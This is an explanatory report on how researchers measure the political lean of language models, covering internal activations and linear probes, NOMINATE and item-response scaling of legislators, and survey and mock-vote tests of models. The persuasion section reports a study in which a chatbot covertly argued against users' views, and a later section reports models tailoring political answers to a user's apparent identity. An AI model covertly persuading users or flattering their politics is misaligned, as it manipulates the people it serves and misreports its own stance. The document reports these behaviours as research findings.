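# Measuring the Political Lean of Language Models from Their Internal Representations

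## What does it mean for a language model to lean politically?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them about taxes, abortion and elections. A model leans politically if it systematically favours one side of contested political questions. Researchers usually look for a lean in a model's outputs, by giving it a questionnaire and scoring its answers. On American politics, the scores are mostly closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Since 2025 some researchers have also examined the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. A simple regression on these numbers can predict political scientists' estimates of where legislators stand, which are based on the legislators' votes. It is harder to tell whether the same numbers could show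 where the model itself stands.

### From text to activations

Suppose a user types "Should the government ban assault rifles?" A language model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta released for anyone to download, each list has 4,096 entries. The lists pass through 32 layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in every list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory, since each layer reads from it and adds to it without erasing what was there.

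Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads, small units that sit side by side in each layer, move information between tokens. At the token "rifles", a head scores the earlier tokens for relevance and copies over information from those that score highly, so that the list at "rifles" can come to reflect that the sentence concerns a ban. A head can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the heads as routers for this reason. The other component, the multilayer perceptron, works on one token at a time. It transforms what the heads have gathered there and often, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), retrieves facts. Leaving out some technical steps, one layer computes:

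new list = old list + outputs of the attention heads + output of the perceptron

After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

An activation is the list of numbers that some part of the network computes while it processes a piece of text. It can be the whole residual stream at one layer or the output of a single attention head. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, recorded each head's output separately. One of the models they studied, Llama-2-7b-chat, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it has 1,024 activations for each prompt.

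### Probes and directions

Nobody can see politics in 4,096 raw numbers. A linear probe is a simple regression or classifier that looks for it. The researcher collects texts with known labels, runs each one through the model, records an activation, and finds one weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label:

predicted label = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here the x's are the entries of the activation and the θ's are the weights. Kim and colleagues chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because an activation may have hundreds or thousands of entries, and with so many weights a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its sample. Researchers usually check for this by having the probe predict labels for texts it was not fitted on.

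The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the texts are place names and the labels are their latitudes, the direction is a kind of north–south axis inside the model. Projecting a new activation onto the direction gives a single number, called a reading. For example, if an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8), the reading would be 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6.

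For politics, the labels can be party membership or a score such as DW-NOMINATE, which places members of Congress between about −1 (liberal) and 1 (conservative) based on their votes. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates the parties, with Republican-leaning text on the positive side. A probe that predicts the labels well shows that the activations contain information about them that a weighted sum can extract, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it writes.

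### Base models and instruct models

In pre-training, the first of two training phases, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author, because it needs some model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches, and some model of everyone in a forum argument to continue the argument. A base model can therefore write in many political voices, and it uses whichever one the opening words suggest. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B the words "Medicare for All would", and it continued "be a disaster for the American people". The same model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege".

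Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, lists three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example dialogues; preference tuning, in which it learns to produce the better of two candidate answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Not every developer uses all three, and Meta used no reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B answered the Medicare prompt with a neutral description of the policy and the abortion prompt with arguments for and against.

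A default model is a model that answers without a persona or political role. Most people who ask about political bias have the default model's lean in mind.

### Knowledge, voice, default stance and influence

The phrase "political bias" covers four things that a model can have separately, and a question about guns is enough to show how they differ.

A model may contain information about what each side believes. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 which senator in each of 5,151 pairs was more likely to support gun control. The scale they built from its answers predicted the grades that the National Rifle Association gives to senators. It also predicted votes on a 2022 gun law that reached the Senate after the model's training data ended. The scale did not simply reproduce general ideology, since it placed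 Bernie Sanders, the most liberal senator on their overall scale, in the middle of the Democrats. The model could give these answers without favouring or opposing a ban on assault rifles.

Voice is the ability to write as a committed supporter of the ban would, and also as a committed opponent would. Knowledge does not guarantee voice, because a model might rank the senators correctly and still produce a gun-rights speech that no gun owner would recognise, or its developer might have trained it to decline the request. Kim and colleagues worked with voice. They asked the model for a statement by a named lawmaker, so the activations they recorded come from a model impersonating that lawmaker.

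A model's default stance is the position it takes when nobody assigns it a role. A model that can argue both sides may still favour one when simply asked a question, or it may favour neither. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put policy questions to 43 models. GPT-4o answered yes to a ban on assault rifles and no to easier concealed-carry permits. The standard prompt told models to pretend to be a US voter, so these answers might have reflected the role, but GPT-4o answered almost identically without that instruction (agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked without role-play, chose neither "support" nor "oppose" on any of 92 questions, including those on gun control. It may still have a default lean, because a model that declines to choose can give one side's arguments more room or better wording.

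Influence is a model's capacity to move a reader's opinion. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control and three other topics, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. GPT-4o was among the models they picked for liberal answers on guns. When the researchers instructed models to argue a side, participants ended up on that side about 10.6 percentage points more often than when the same models had no such instruction. Without the instruction, the researchers detected no effect across the four topics, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect they had decided in advance to care about. So a model can have a measurable default stance on guns without changing its readers' opinions, and an instruction to argue for the ban can make a model persuasive whatever its default answer.

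The finding for uninstructed models may not hold in every setting. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a model shifted opinions even when nobody had told the model to persuade. The effect also depends on whether the subject comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. For 40% of the users in the covert group, basic income never came up. Persuasion can last when it does occur. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o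 remained a month later.

### Lean and bias

In statistics, bias is the distance between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would then be distance from neutrality, but nobody has settled what neutrality is, so Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term. They measure ideology, which they define as a pattern of expressed positions, like a senator's voting record, with no claim about inner belief. A lean measured in a model's outputs is this kind of pattern. For example, anyone can check whether GPT-4o's answers on guns resemble those of strong Democrats more than those of strong Republicans without defining a neutral point.

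Calling a model biased requires a neutral point to compare it with. On Aldahoul and colleagues' gun-control scale, the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1, so the midpoint is 0.5, but the median voter is at 0.33. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.43, which is to the right of the median voter and to the left of the midpoint. Whether it is biased, and in which direction, depends on which of these counts as neutral. Neutrality could also be defined in other ways, such as declining to take a side.

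Asking a model for its own idea of the centre does not help much. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models told to be centrist responded much as they did with no instruction, yet their answers to individual propositions added up to a libertarian-left position on the Political Compass, a popular online test.

### Why look inside, and what might be there

A language model's answers to political questions depend partly on details of the prompt that have little to do with policy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. By default, the answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the user began with "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to 14–43%. A model's answer about assault rifles may therefore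 depend as much on who seems to be asking as on any stable stance. Who seems to be asking can also affect the model's activations, since the model computes them from the same prompt, but activations still offer a second kind of evidence.

Training is another reason to measure internal representations, because it can change a model's output without changing what the model represents. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of three models on survey questions. The base versions' answers were mostly near the political centre, while the instruct versions' answers were close to those of strong Democrats. Tam used unfinished sentences and found that post-training replaced partisan text with balanced text. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a question that allows only "support" or "oppose" rules out a balanced reply. Tam also found that the partisan direction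 remained inside the model after post-training, but the range of readings along it shrank from 1.75 to 0.40. Tam acknowledges that, because the direction came from the instruct model, the base model's readings along it may not have a partisan meaning.

Evidence from outside politics also suggests that a model's answers can fail to reflect information it represents internally. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models could judge the truth of statements with and without negation. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, base or post-trained, but several base models answered as if the information were missing. Post-training corrected their answers, mostly by changing how the information reached the output. If political information behaves similarly, training a model to give even-handed replies about rifles could leave its internal representation of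 the two camps largely unchanged.

But a model can have that picture without having an opinion. Any model that predicts political text well has to distinguish a gun-rights speech from a gun-control speech, because different words come next. It would therefore develop a direction that separates them whether or not it preferred one side. Marks and colleagues argue that a model uses the same internal representations for the Assistant as for the other characters it simulates. A direction fitted to senators might therefore also register the Assistant's own stance, but a strongly conservative reading might only mean that the text is by or about a conservative. Tam's direction produces a number for any text, including "The best way to cook a steak is" as well as a sentence on abortion. A reading is evidence of a lean only if it tracks which side the default model favours, beyond which side the model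 is reading about.

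## How do political scientists place legislators on a scale?

DW-NOMINATE scores are estimates, and any errors in them carry over to a probe trained on them, but researchers who train such probes treat the scores as given. The scores are computed from a table with a row for each member of Congress, a column for each roll call (a vote in which the clerk records every member's choice) and a yea or nay in most cells. The scaling procedure estimates each member's position from who voted with whom, without using the text of the bills or the members' party labels.

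### The spatial model

Political scientists start from the spatial model of voting, in which each legislator has a most preferred policy, called an ideal point, and likes other policies less the further they are from it. In *NOMINATE and American Political History*, Everson, Valelly and Wiseman give the example of a moderate hawk whose ideal point is $300 billion in defence spending. This legislator would be less happy with $250 billion and unhappier still with $200 billion, but would also think $400 billion foolish.

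A roll call offers two outcomes, one if the bill passes and one if it fails, and a legislator tends to vote for the nearer one. The cutpoint is the midpoint between the outcomes, where a legislator is equally likely to vote yea or nay. Legislators also vote for reasons unrelated to policy, and the model treats such votes as random error. Everson and colleagues give the example of the hawk voting for a smaller budget because a dovish niece has promised dinner and the opera, in a case where the larger budget will pass anyway.

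One line can cover many subjects because political opinions on different issues tend to go together. According to *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* (Poole, Lewis and colleagues), a member of Congress who favours a higher minimum wage and federally funded health care is also likely to favour affirmative action, higher taxes and lower defence spending. But *X-Politics* (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, 2009) finds that votes between about 1937 and 1970 required a second dimension, mainly for civil rights.

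### Four members and three bills

A small example shows how positions follow from votes. Suppose four members vote on three bills:

| Member | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y | Y | Y |
| B | N | Y | Y |
| C | N | N | Y |
| D | N | N | N |

Only A votes for bill 1, so its cutpoint lies between A and everyone else. A and B vote for bill 2, so its cutpoint separates them from C and D. On bill 3 the cutpoint separates D from the rest. Apart from its mirror image, just one arrangement satisfies all of this:

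A … cutpoint 1 … B … cutpoint 2 … C … cutpoint 3 … D

A new legislator who votes NYY belongs between cutpoints 1 and 2, in the same gap as B. Only another bill on which the two voted differently could separate them.

A newcomer who votes YNY does not fit anywhere on this scale. The yea on bill 1 requires a position to the left of cutpoint 1, but the nay on bill 2 requires a position to the right of cutpoint 2, which is to the right of cutpoint 1. A model that allows for error has to treat at least one of these votes as an error. If the error was on bill 2, the newcomer belongs with A, and if it was on bill 1, with C. In the simplest statistical version, which uses a logistic curve and assumes that every bill divides the members equally sharply, a member's position depends only on the number of yeas. YNY then gets the same position as NYY, next to B, so a member can be placed in the middle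 without holding a moderate view on anything.

The table gives an order but no distances. B could be right beside A or far away, and the votes would be the same. Poole and colleagues warn that their program handles such error-free tables badly for this reason. Inconsistent votes provide information about distance, because a member close to a bill's cutpoint votes with the other side fairly often, while a member far from it almost never does.

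### NOMINATE

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method, NOMINATE (short for Nominal Three-Step Estimation), in the early 1980s. It gives each legislator a bell-shaped utility function, where utility means how much the legislator values an outcome. In one dimension, the version that Poole and colleagues describe is:

utility of an outcome = β × exp(−w²d²/2)

Here d is the distance from the legislator's ideal point to the outcome, w is a weight that sets how quickly utility falls with distance, and β sets how much policy matters relative to random error. The probability of a yea is then:

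P(yea) = exp(u_yea) / (exp(u_yea) + exp(u_nay))

where u_yea and u_nay are the utilities of the two outcomes. The program starts with w = 0.5 and β = 15. With those values, consider a legislator at 0.2 who must choose between a yea outcome at 0 and a nay outcome at 0.8. The distances are 0.2 and 0.6, the utilities are 14.93 and 14.34, and the probability of a yea is about 0.64. Doubling β to 30 raises it to 0.76, because random error now counts for less.

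Because the bell-shaped curve flattens out far from its peak, a legislator who is far from both outcomes gets little utility from either and is nearly indifferent between them.

With real data, the analyst knows only the votes and has to estimate the legislators' positions and the bills' outcomes together. NOMINATE does this by maximum likelihood, searching for the values that make the observed votes most probable. It first holds the legislators' positions fixed and estimates the bills' outcomes, then holds the outcomes fixed and estimates the positions, and finally adjusts β or the weights. It repeats this cycle until the new estimates correlate with the previous ones at 0.99 or higher. Everson and colleagues compare the search to finding the top of a hilly field by always stepping in the steepest upward direction, which can end on a lower hill unless one tries several starting places.

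### The item-response model

Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, replaced the bell curve with a simpler rule, in which utility falls with the square of the distance. Let x be the legislator's ideal point, p the position of the yea outcome and q the position of the nay outcome. Before random error, the advantage of voting yea is:

(x − q)² − (x − p)² = 2(p − q)x − (p² − q²)

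The x² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line in x. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the random error, gives the model's usual form:

P(yea) = Φ(βx − α), with β = 2(p − q)/σ and α = (p² − q²)/σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5, large positive numbers into values near 1, and large negative numbers into values near 0. β is the bill's discrimination. Its size shows how sharply the bill divides members, and its sign shows which end of the scale the yea votes come from. (This β is not the same as NOMINATE's β.) α is the bill's difficulty. The probability is one half where βx = α, so the cutpoint is α/β, which equals (p + q)/2, the midpoint between the outcomes.

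Suppose the yea outcome is at 0.5, the nay outcome is at −0.5 and σ is 1. Then β = 2 and α = 0, and a member at x = 0.4 votes yea with probability Φ(2 × 0.4 − 0) = Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. A member at −0.4 votes yea with probability 0.21. If β were only 0.2, the member at 0.4 would vote yea with probability 0.53, and we could infer almost nothing about anyone's position from the vote.

Educational testers use the same equation, with x as a pupil's ability, exam questions in place of bills, and correct answers in place of yeas. They call a question an "item," which is why political scientists call this an item-response model.

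Clinton and colleagues estimated legislators' positions with Bayesian simulation, which produces a best guess and a range of plausible positions for each member. For the Senate of 1999–2000, they found a 0.98 probability that Susan Collins was the 50th senator from the left. The identity of the 33rd senator, whose vote matters for overriding a veto, was much less certain, with 22 senators having a discernible chance of holding that position.

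The choice of estimator often matters little in practice. For the House of the same years, Clinton and colleagues' estimates correlated at 0.996 with estimates from W-NOMINATE, the version of NOMINATE for a single legislature. The main difference was among the most liberal Democrats. W-NOMINATE had discarded very lopsided votes, which are among the few that can distinguish extreme members from one another.

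### What the votes leave open

Even an unlimited number of votes cannot determine the scale's unit, centre or direction, because different positions and bill parameters can give the same predicted probabilities. Statisticians call this an identification problem. For the member at 0.4 and the bill with β = 2 and α = 0, βx − α is 0.8. It is still 0.8 if the analyst doubles every member's position and halves every bill's β. If every member moves one unit to the right, raising this bill's α to 2 keeps the value the same, since 2 × 1.4 − 2 = 0.8. Changing the sign of every position and every β also leaves it unchanged, since −2 × −0.4 = 0.8.

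A two-dimensional map of legislators can also be rotated. McCarty and colleagues compare scaling to drawing a map from a table of driving distances between cities. The distances determine where the cities lie relative to one another, but not which way the map is turned.

Analysts can remove this freedom by fixing the positions of some legislators, called anchors. Clinton and colleagues fixed Ted Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, at 1. Fixing two points on a line sets its direction, centre and unit. In d dimensions the analyst must fix d(d + 1) numbers, so a two-dimensional map needs six, the coordinates of three legislators. Analysts can instead give the members' scores an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but left and right can then still swap places. NOMINATE keeps its scores between −1 and 1, and the user names a member whose score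 should be positive.

The analyst therefore chooses what zero means. It can be the midpoint between Kennedy and Helms or the position of the average senator, and there is no particular reason to treat either one as politically neutral.

Comparing two groups raises the same problem, since each group has its own scale. Poole and colleagues give the example of the 1st and 109th Senates, which were more than two centuries apart. Those Senates had no members in common, so their votes can't place James Monroe relative to Barack Obama. Analysts need a bridge between the groups, such as a person who belonged to both. *Weekly Update of "Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores*, from Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE scores, describes a joint scale for the House and Senate that used the 650 people who had served in both.

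The other kind of bridge is a bridging item, a question or vote that both groups answered. Bailey (2021), in *Bridge Ideal Points*, provides data for comparing members of Congress and Supreme Court justices, including 175 roll calls on which the House and Senate voted on identical legislation. The arithmetic is easy to see with two bills. Suppose their cutpoints are 0 and 0.4 on the House's own scale and 0.1 and 0.9 on the Senate's. The conversion must then be:

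Senate position = 0.1 + 2 × House position

and a representative at 0.3 belongs at 0.7 among the senators. Real applications use many bridges and estimate everything together, because each cutpoint is itself uncertain.

Every bridge depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the votes alone. A politician who moves from the House to the Senate may change views, and the same bill may raise different considerations in the two chambers. Educational testers face a similar problem. If one group does better on a question, its members may be more able, or the question may suit their culture. Clinton and colleagues point out that testers can separate these explanations only if they have other questions known to be fair to both groups. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, warn that simply pooling two data sets can bias the estimates,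 especially when the data sets come from different populations.

### Linking Congresses over time

DW-NOMINATE, the dynamic version of NOMINATE, uses returning members to place successive Congresses on the same scale. McCarty and colleagues applied it to roll calls from 1789 to 2007. They let a member's position change over a career, but only along a straight line. Without some such limit, a Congress whose members had all shifted to the right would look the same as one whose members had stayed put while the bills moved to the left.

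The main versions of NOMINATE differ in how they handle change:

| Version | What it assumes about a member's position |
|---|---|
| W-NOMINATE | One position within a single legislature, with no link to others |
| DW-NOMINATE | Steady movement along a straight line over a career |
| Common Space | One fixed position for a whole career, in both chambers |
| Nokken–Poole | A new position in every Congress, measured against fixed bills |

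Voteview's *One Congress at a Time DW-NOMINATE (Nokken-Poole)* describes the Nokken–Poole version, which first holds each member's position fixed to estimate the bills, then holds the bills fixed and estimates each member separately in every Congress. This suits studies of politicians who change party. Existing scores can also change, because the program estimates a career from a voting record that grows with each new Congress. Voteview notes that recent members' scores shift slightly as a result. Anyone who uses the scores as labels should record the version and download date.

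Historians of Congress have criticized the straight-line rule. Bateman and Lapinski object to it in *Ideal Points and American Political Development* (2016), and Caughey and Schickler (2016) argue that it handles rapid change and reversals of direction badly. Their example is the Southern Democrats of the New Deal era, whom a more flexible model fitted better.

In the same journal issue, McCarty's *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE* (2016) replies that many of the criticisms are valid but that critics overstate their practical importance. McCarty agrees that real changes of position can matter historically, and points to the Nokken–Poole scores as one way to study them. A drawback of the flexible model is that the votes do not determine how much drift it should allow from one period to the next, so the analyst has to choose. McCarty complains that Caughey and Schickler did not report their choice.

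### How well the scores fit

The simplest test of fit is the share of individual votes that the model classifies correctly, where a predicted probability of yea above one half counts as a yea. Clinton and colleagues' one-dimensional model correctly classified 89.9% of 444,326 votes in the House of 1999–2000. McCarty and colleagues report about 93% for the 110th Congress, which began in 2007.

These percentages flatter the model, because many votes are lopsided. On a 95–5 vote, guessing that everyone sides with the majority is already 95% accurate. Political scientists therefore also report the proportional reduction in error:

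PRE = (votes on the losing side − classification errors) / votes on the losing side

The Senate passed the Open Housing Act of 1968 by 71 to 20. McCarty and colleagues' model classified 97% of the votes correctly, compared with 78% for guessing that every senator voted "yea". Guessing would have made 20 errors and the model made three, so the model's proportional reduction in error (PRE) is (20 − 3)/20 = 0.85.

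The two measures can give quite different impressions of fit across a whole Congress. In Poole and colleagues' analysis of the 1967–68 Senate, one dimension classified 80.5% of votes correctly, but the PRE over all the votes was only 0.35, because always guessing the majority side would have been right about 70% of the time. Adding a second dimension raised the PRE to 0.48. Both measure how well positions reproduce votes, not why members voted as they did. For example, a legislature in which everyone obeyed a party leader would fit a single dimension perfectly.

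### Ideology or party loyalty?

The most common criticism of the scores is based on that possibility. R Street, a Washington think tank, argues that nothing in the algorithm supports calling one end of the scale "very liberal" instead of "very likely to toe the Democratic line". If party leaders press members to vote together, the standard model counts the effect as a difference in what members want, which makes the parties look further apart than they are.

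Clinton and colleagues tested for this in the Senate of 1997–98 by adding a term to the equation for each close vote:

βx − α + δD

D is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, and δ is the extra push towards yea that Democrats received relative to Republicans. In effect, each party gets its own cutpoint. The researchers found a clear party push on 93 of 277 close votes. Even the smallest of these pushes raised an otherwise undecided Democrat's chance of voting yea to 73% and lowered an otherwise undecided Republican's to 27%.

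The adjustment also changed legislators' estimated positions. The standard model placed every Democrat to the left of every Republican, but the expanded model placed John Breaux, the most conservative Democrat, at roughly the same point as Arlen Specter and James Jeffords, the most liberal Republicans. The parties remained well apart on average.

This result depends on the assumption that parties applied no pressure on votes decided by 65% or more. Clinton and colleagues needed it because the model could not compare a Democrat with a Republican if parties might influence every vote. An earlier test by Snyder and Groseclose had relied on lopsided votes in a similar way, and McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal criticized it in *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach*, an appendix to a 2001 paper. They simulated votes with no party pressure to show that the test was likely to find some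 anyway. Clinton and colleagues' method estimates positions and party effects together, which they argue makes it less prone to such bias. They also caution that δ could reflect lobbying by activists who target one party.

McCarty adds in a 2016 defence that DW-NOMINATE explains differences among Republicans on measures proposed by a Republican administration. Party membership alone could not explain those differences. This is good evidence that the scores contain more than party, though it doesn't show how much of the distance between the parties is due to party discipline. McCarty is fairly modest about what the scores measure, calling it "ideo-lite" to distinguish it from the "theory-seminar" ideologies of intellectuals. The Bulwark, an American political magazine, treats this as a concession that the scores capture something only a bit like ideology in the usual sense.

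### Control of the agenda

Members can vote only on what reaches the floor, and party leaders largely decide what does. Everson and colleagues cite a report on New York's state legislature, where members introduced 16,892 bills in 2002 and enacted 693, most of them almost unanimously. A unanimous vote does not show how members' positions differ, and a bill that leaders hold back produces no vote to analyse. If leaders avoid subjects that divide their own party, its members will look more alike than they are.

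One response is to compare votes with evidence that leaders don't control. Meisels and colleagues discuss positions that researchers have estimated from campaign donations and from the platforms on candidates' websites, where candidates can raise almost any issue. These measures agree closely with roll-call scores across all politicians, because they all separate Democrats from Republicans, but the agreement is weak within each party. The distance between the parties is therefore a robust finding, but whether one Democrat is to the left of another can depend on the kind of evidence. Meisels and colleagues propose a consensus score that preserves, as far as possible, the distances between politicians that the measures share.

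Bateman and Lapinski similarly object that a single score merges distinct policy areas. McCarty answers that careful use of DW-NOMINATE can deal with most such problems. For example, an analyst can combine a member's two coordinates in the proportions that fit a particular vote, which gives a position for that vote while still drawing on the member's whole record. This method cannot recover positions on bills that leaders never let members vote on.

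### Left-wing members who look moderate

The spatial model assumes that someone who votes against a liberal bill wants something more conservative. But some members vote against their own party's bills because the bills don't go far enough. *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis 2026) traces the effect of such votes on scores in the 2019–20 House. On an emergency spending bill that included money for the border, these four were the only Democrats to vote no, along with all but three Republicans. NOMINATE treated their votes as conservative. Among 58 first-term Democrats with scores, it ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez 29th from the left and Rashida Tlaib 34th.

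A few such votes can outweigh many ordinary ones. For example, a Democrat might vote yea with the party on 100 bills and nay on one more, where each bill has a cutpoint of 0 and a β of −4. If the Democrat is at −1, the item-response model gives each loyal vote a probability of 0.99997 and the defection a probability of 0.00003. At −0.6, each loyal vote is slightly less probable, at 0.992, but the defection is about 260 times more probable, at 0.008. The product of these probabilities is over 100 times higher at −0.6 than at −1, so the single defection moves the estimate towards the centre. Votes that divide the left of the party from everyone else would pull it back, but they are less common.

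Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, changed the model to allow for this. When at least 90% of the majority party votes yea, their version gives each member of that party a personal probability, ρ, of voting nay in protest:

P(yea) = (1 − ρ) × Λ(β(x − α))

Λ is the logistic curve, which is similar in shape to Φ. In this notation, α is the cutpoint itself. A member with a 95% chance of preferring the bill and a ρ of 0.1 has an 85.5% chance of voting yea. The model estimates ρ separately from ideology, so two equally liberal members can differ in how often they protest.

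In the House of 2021–22, the standard model ranked the Squad, six outspoken progressive Democrats, between the 56th and the 187th most liberal members, while the adjusted model ranked them among the seven most liberal. The adjusted model did not move every Democratic rebel to the left. Jared Golden of Maine was the only Democrat to vote against a bill expanding background checks on gun buyers, but remained the most moderate Democrat because the rest of his votes fitted that position. The problem also affects Republicans. The standard model placed a group of conservatives who repeatedly refused to back Kevin McCarthy for Speaker in 2023 closer to mainstream Republicans than the adjusted model did.

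Fowler and Lewis designed their model with the Squad in mind, so moving the Squad to the left is weak evidence that the model works in general. A better test compares its scores with positions estimated from campaign donations instead of votes. Within the majority party, the new scores correlated with those positions more strongly than the standard scores did in 20 of 21 Congresses, most of which met before the Squad arrived. Adding ordinary dimensions to the standard model did not produce the same correction.

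Fewer than one in 500 votes is a protest, and Fowler and Lewis expect the adjustment to make only a modest difference in most research. The adjustment also matters less for NOMINATE, whose bell-shaped utility makes a protest by an extreme member less improbable. But the errors are concentrated among the members most observers would use as examples of the far left or far right, whom an analyst is most likely to choose as anchors.

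## What do questionnaires and mock votes reveal about models?

Language models don't have voting records as members of Congress do, so researchers who want to place a model politically have to ask it for positions. They do this in four main ways, all of which measure lean in the model's outputs. In an agree-or-disagree test, the model responds to short propositions, and a scoring rule turns its answers into coordinates. With opinion poll questions, researchers can compare the model's answers with those of thousands of people. In a mock roll call, the model votes on bills that Congress has already voted on. In a writing task, the model produces an essay, a speech or an ordinary answer, and people or other AI models rate the text for slant.

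### Early findings and the forced-choice objection

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked the models of the time questions from American opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal and highly educated Americans than like the general public. Other early studies used the Political Compass or more inventive tests. In one that Aldahoul and colleagues describe, ChatGPT wrote limericks about 14 politicians, and those about liberals tended to be kinder. The pattern has lasted. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, all but xAI's Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted.

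In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) objected that many of these results depended on forcing models to choose. Models often declined to pick an option, so researchers added instructions that made them pick one. The models gave different answers without these instructions, when the instructions were worded differently, and when they could reply at length.

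A forced choice can also make a model look moderate when it is ignoring the questions. The Political Compass offers four levels of agreement with each of 62 propositions, and its scoring rule is secret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and worked out the rule from the scores. Both axes run from −10 to 10, and random answers average 0 on each. A model that always picks the first option also averages 0 across different orders of the options. A score near the centre could therefore come from moderate views or from ignoring the propositions, and the paper warns against reading such scores in the smallest models as centrism. A single test can also give an apparent lean to a model that has none, because random answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis.

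Aldahoul and colleagues found an extreme case in the base version of Mistral Nemo, which answered "Support" to every survey question when that option came first and "Oppose" to every question when "Oppose" came first. Averaging the two runs would have made the model look perfectly centrist, so the researchers dropped it from that comparison.

### Models in Congress, in court and in a survey

Aldahoul and colleagues gave their 43 models three tests that political actors or voters had already taken. In one, a mock roll call, they told each model to pretend to be a member of the House and vote yea, vote nay or abstain on 1,221 bills, given only a description of each. They combined the answers with the votes of 1,327 real members who served from 2007 onwards, and used W-NOMINATE to place models and members on the same scale. Using the bills as bridging items in this way assumes that a bill raises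 the same considerations for a model as for a legislator.

In the second test, the model played a judge and picked a side in 1,749 Supreme Court cases. The researchers used an item-response model to place language models and justices on one scale, with Antonin Scalia as the conservative anchor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg as the liberal anchor. In the third test, the model played a voter and answered 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the answers that varies most among respondents. That sum accounted for 32% of the variation.

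| Test | Where the models fall | Among the most conservative models | Among the most liberal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | Mostly between the two parties | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B |
| Supreme Court cases | All to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Calme 3.3 3B |
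| Survey questions | All on the Democratic side | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE | GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B |

On the survey, the most liberal models were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative ones were close to the average weak Democrat. The tests therefore give different results for how far left the models are, and they also rank the models differently. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models in the mock votes in Congress and in court but one of the most liberal on the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE ranked further left in Congress than on the survey.

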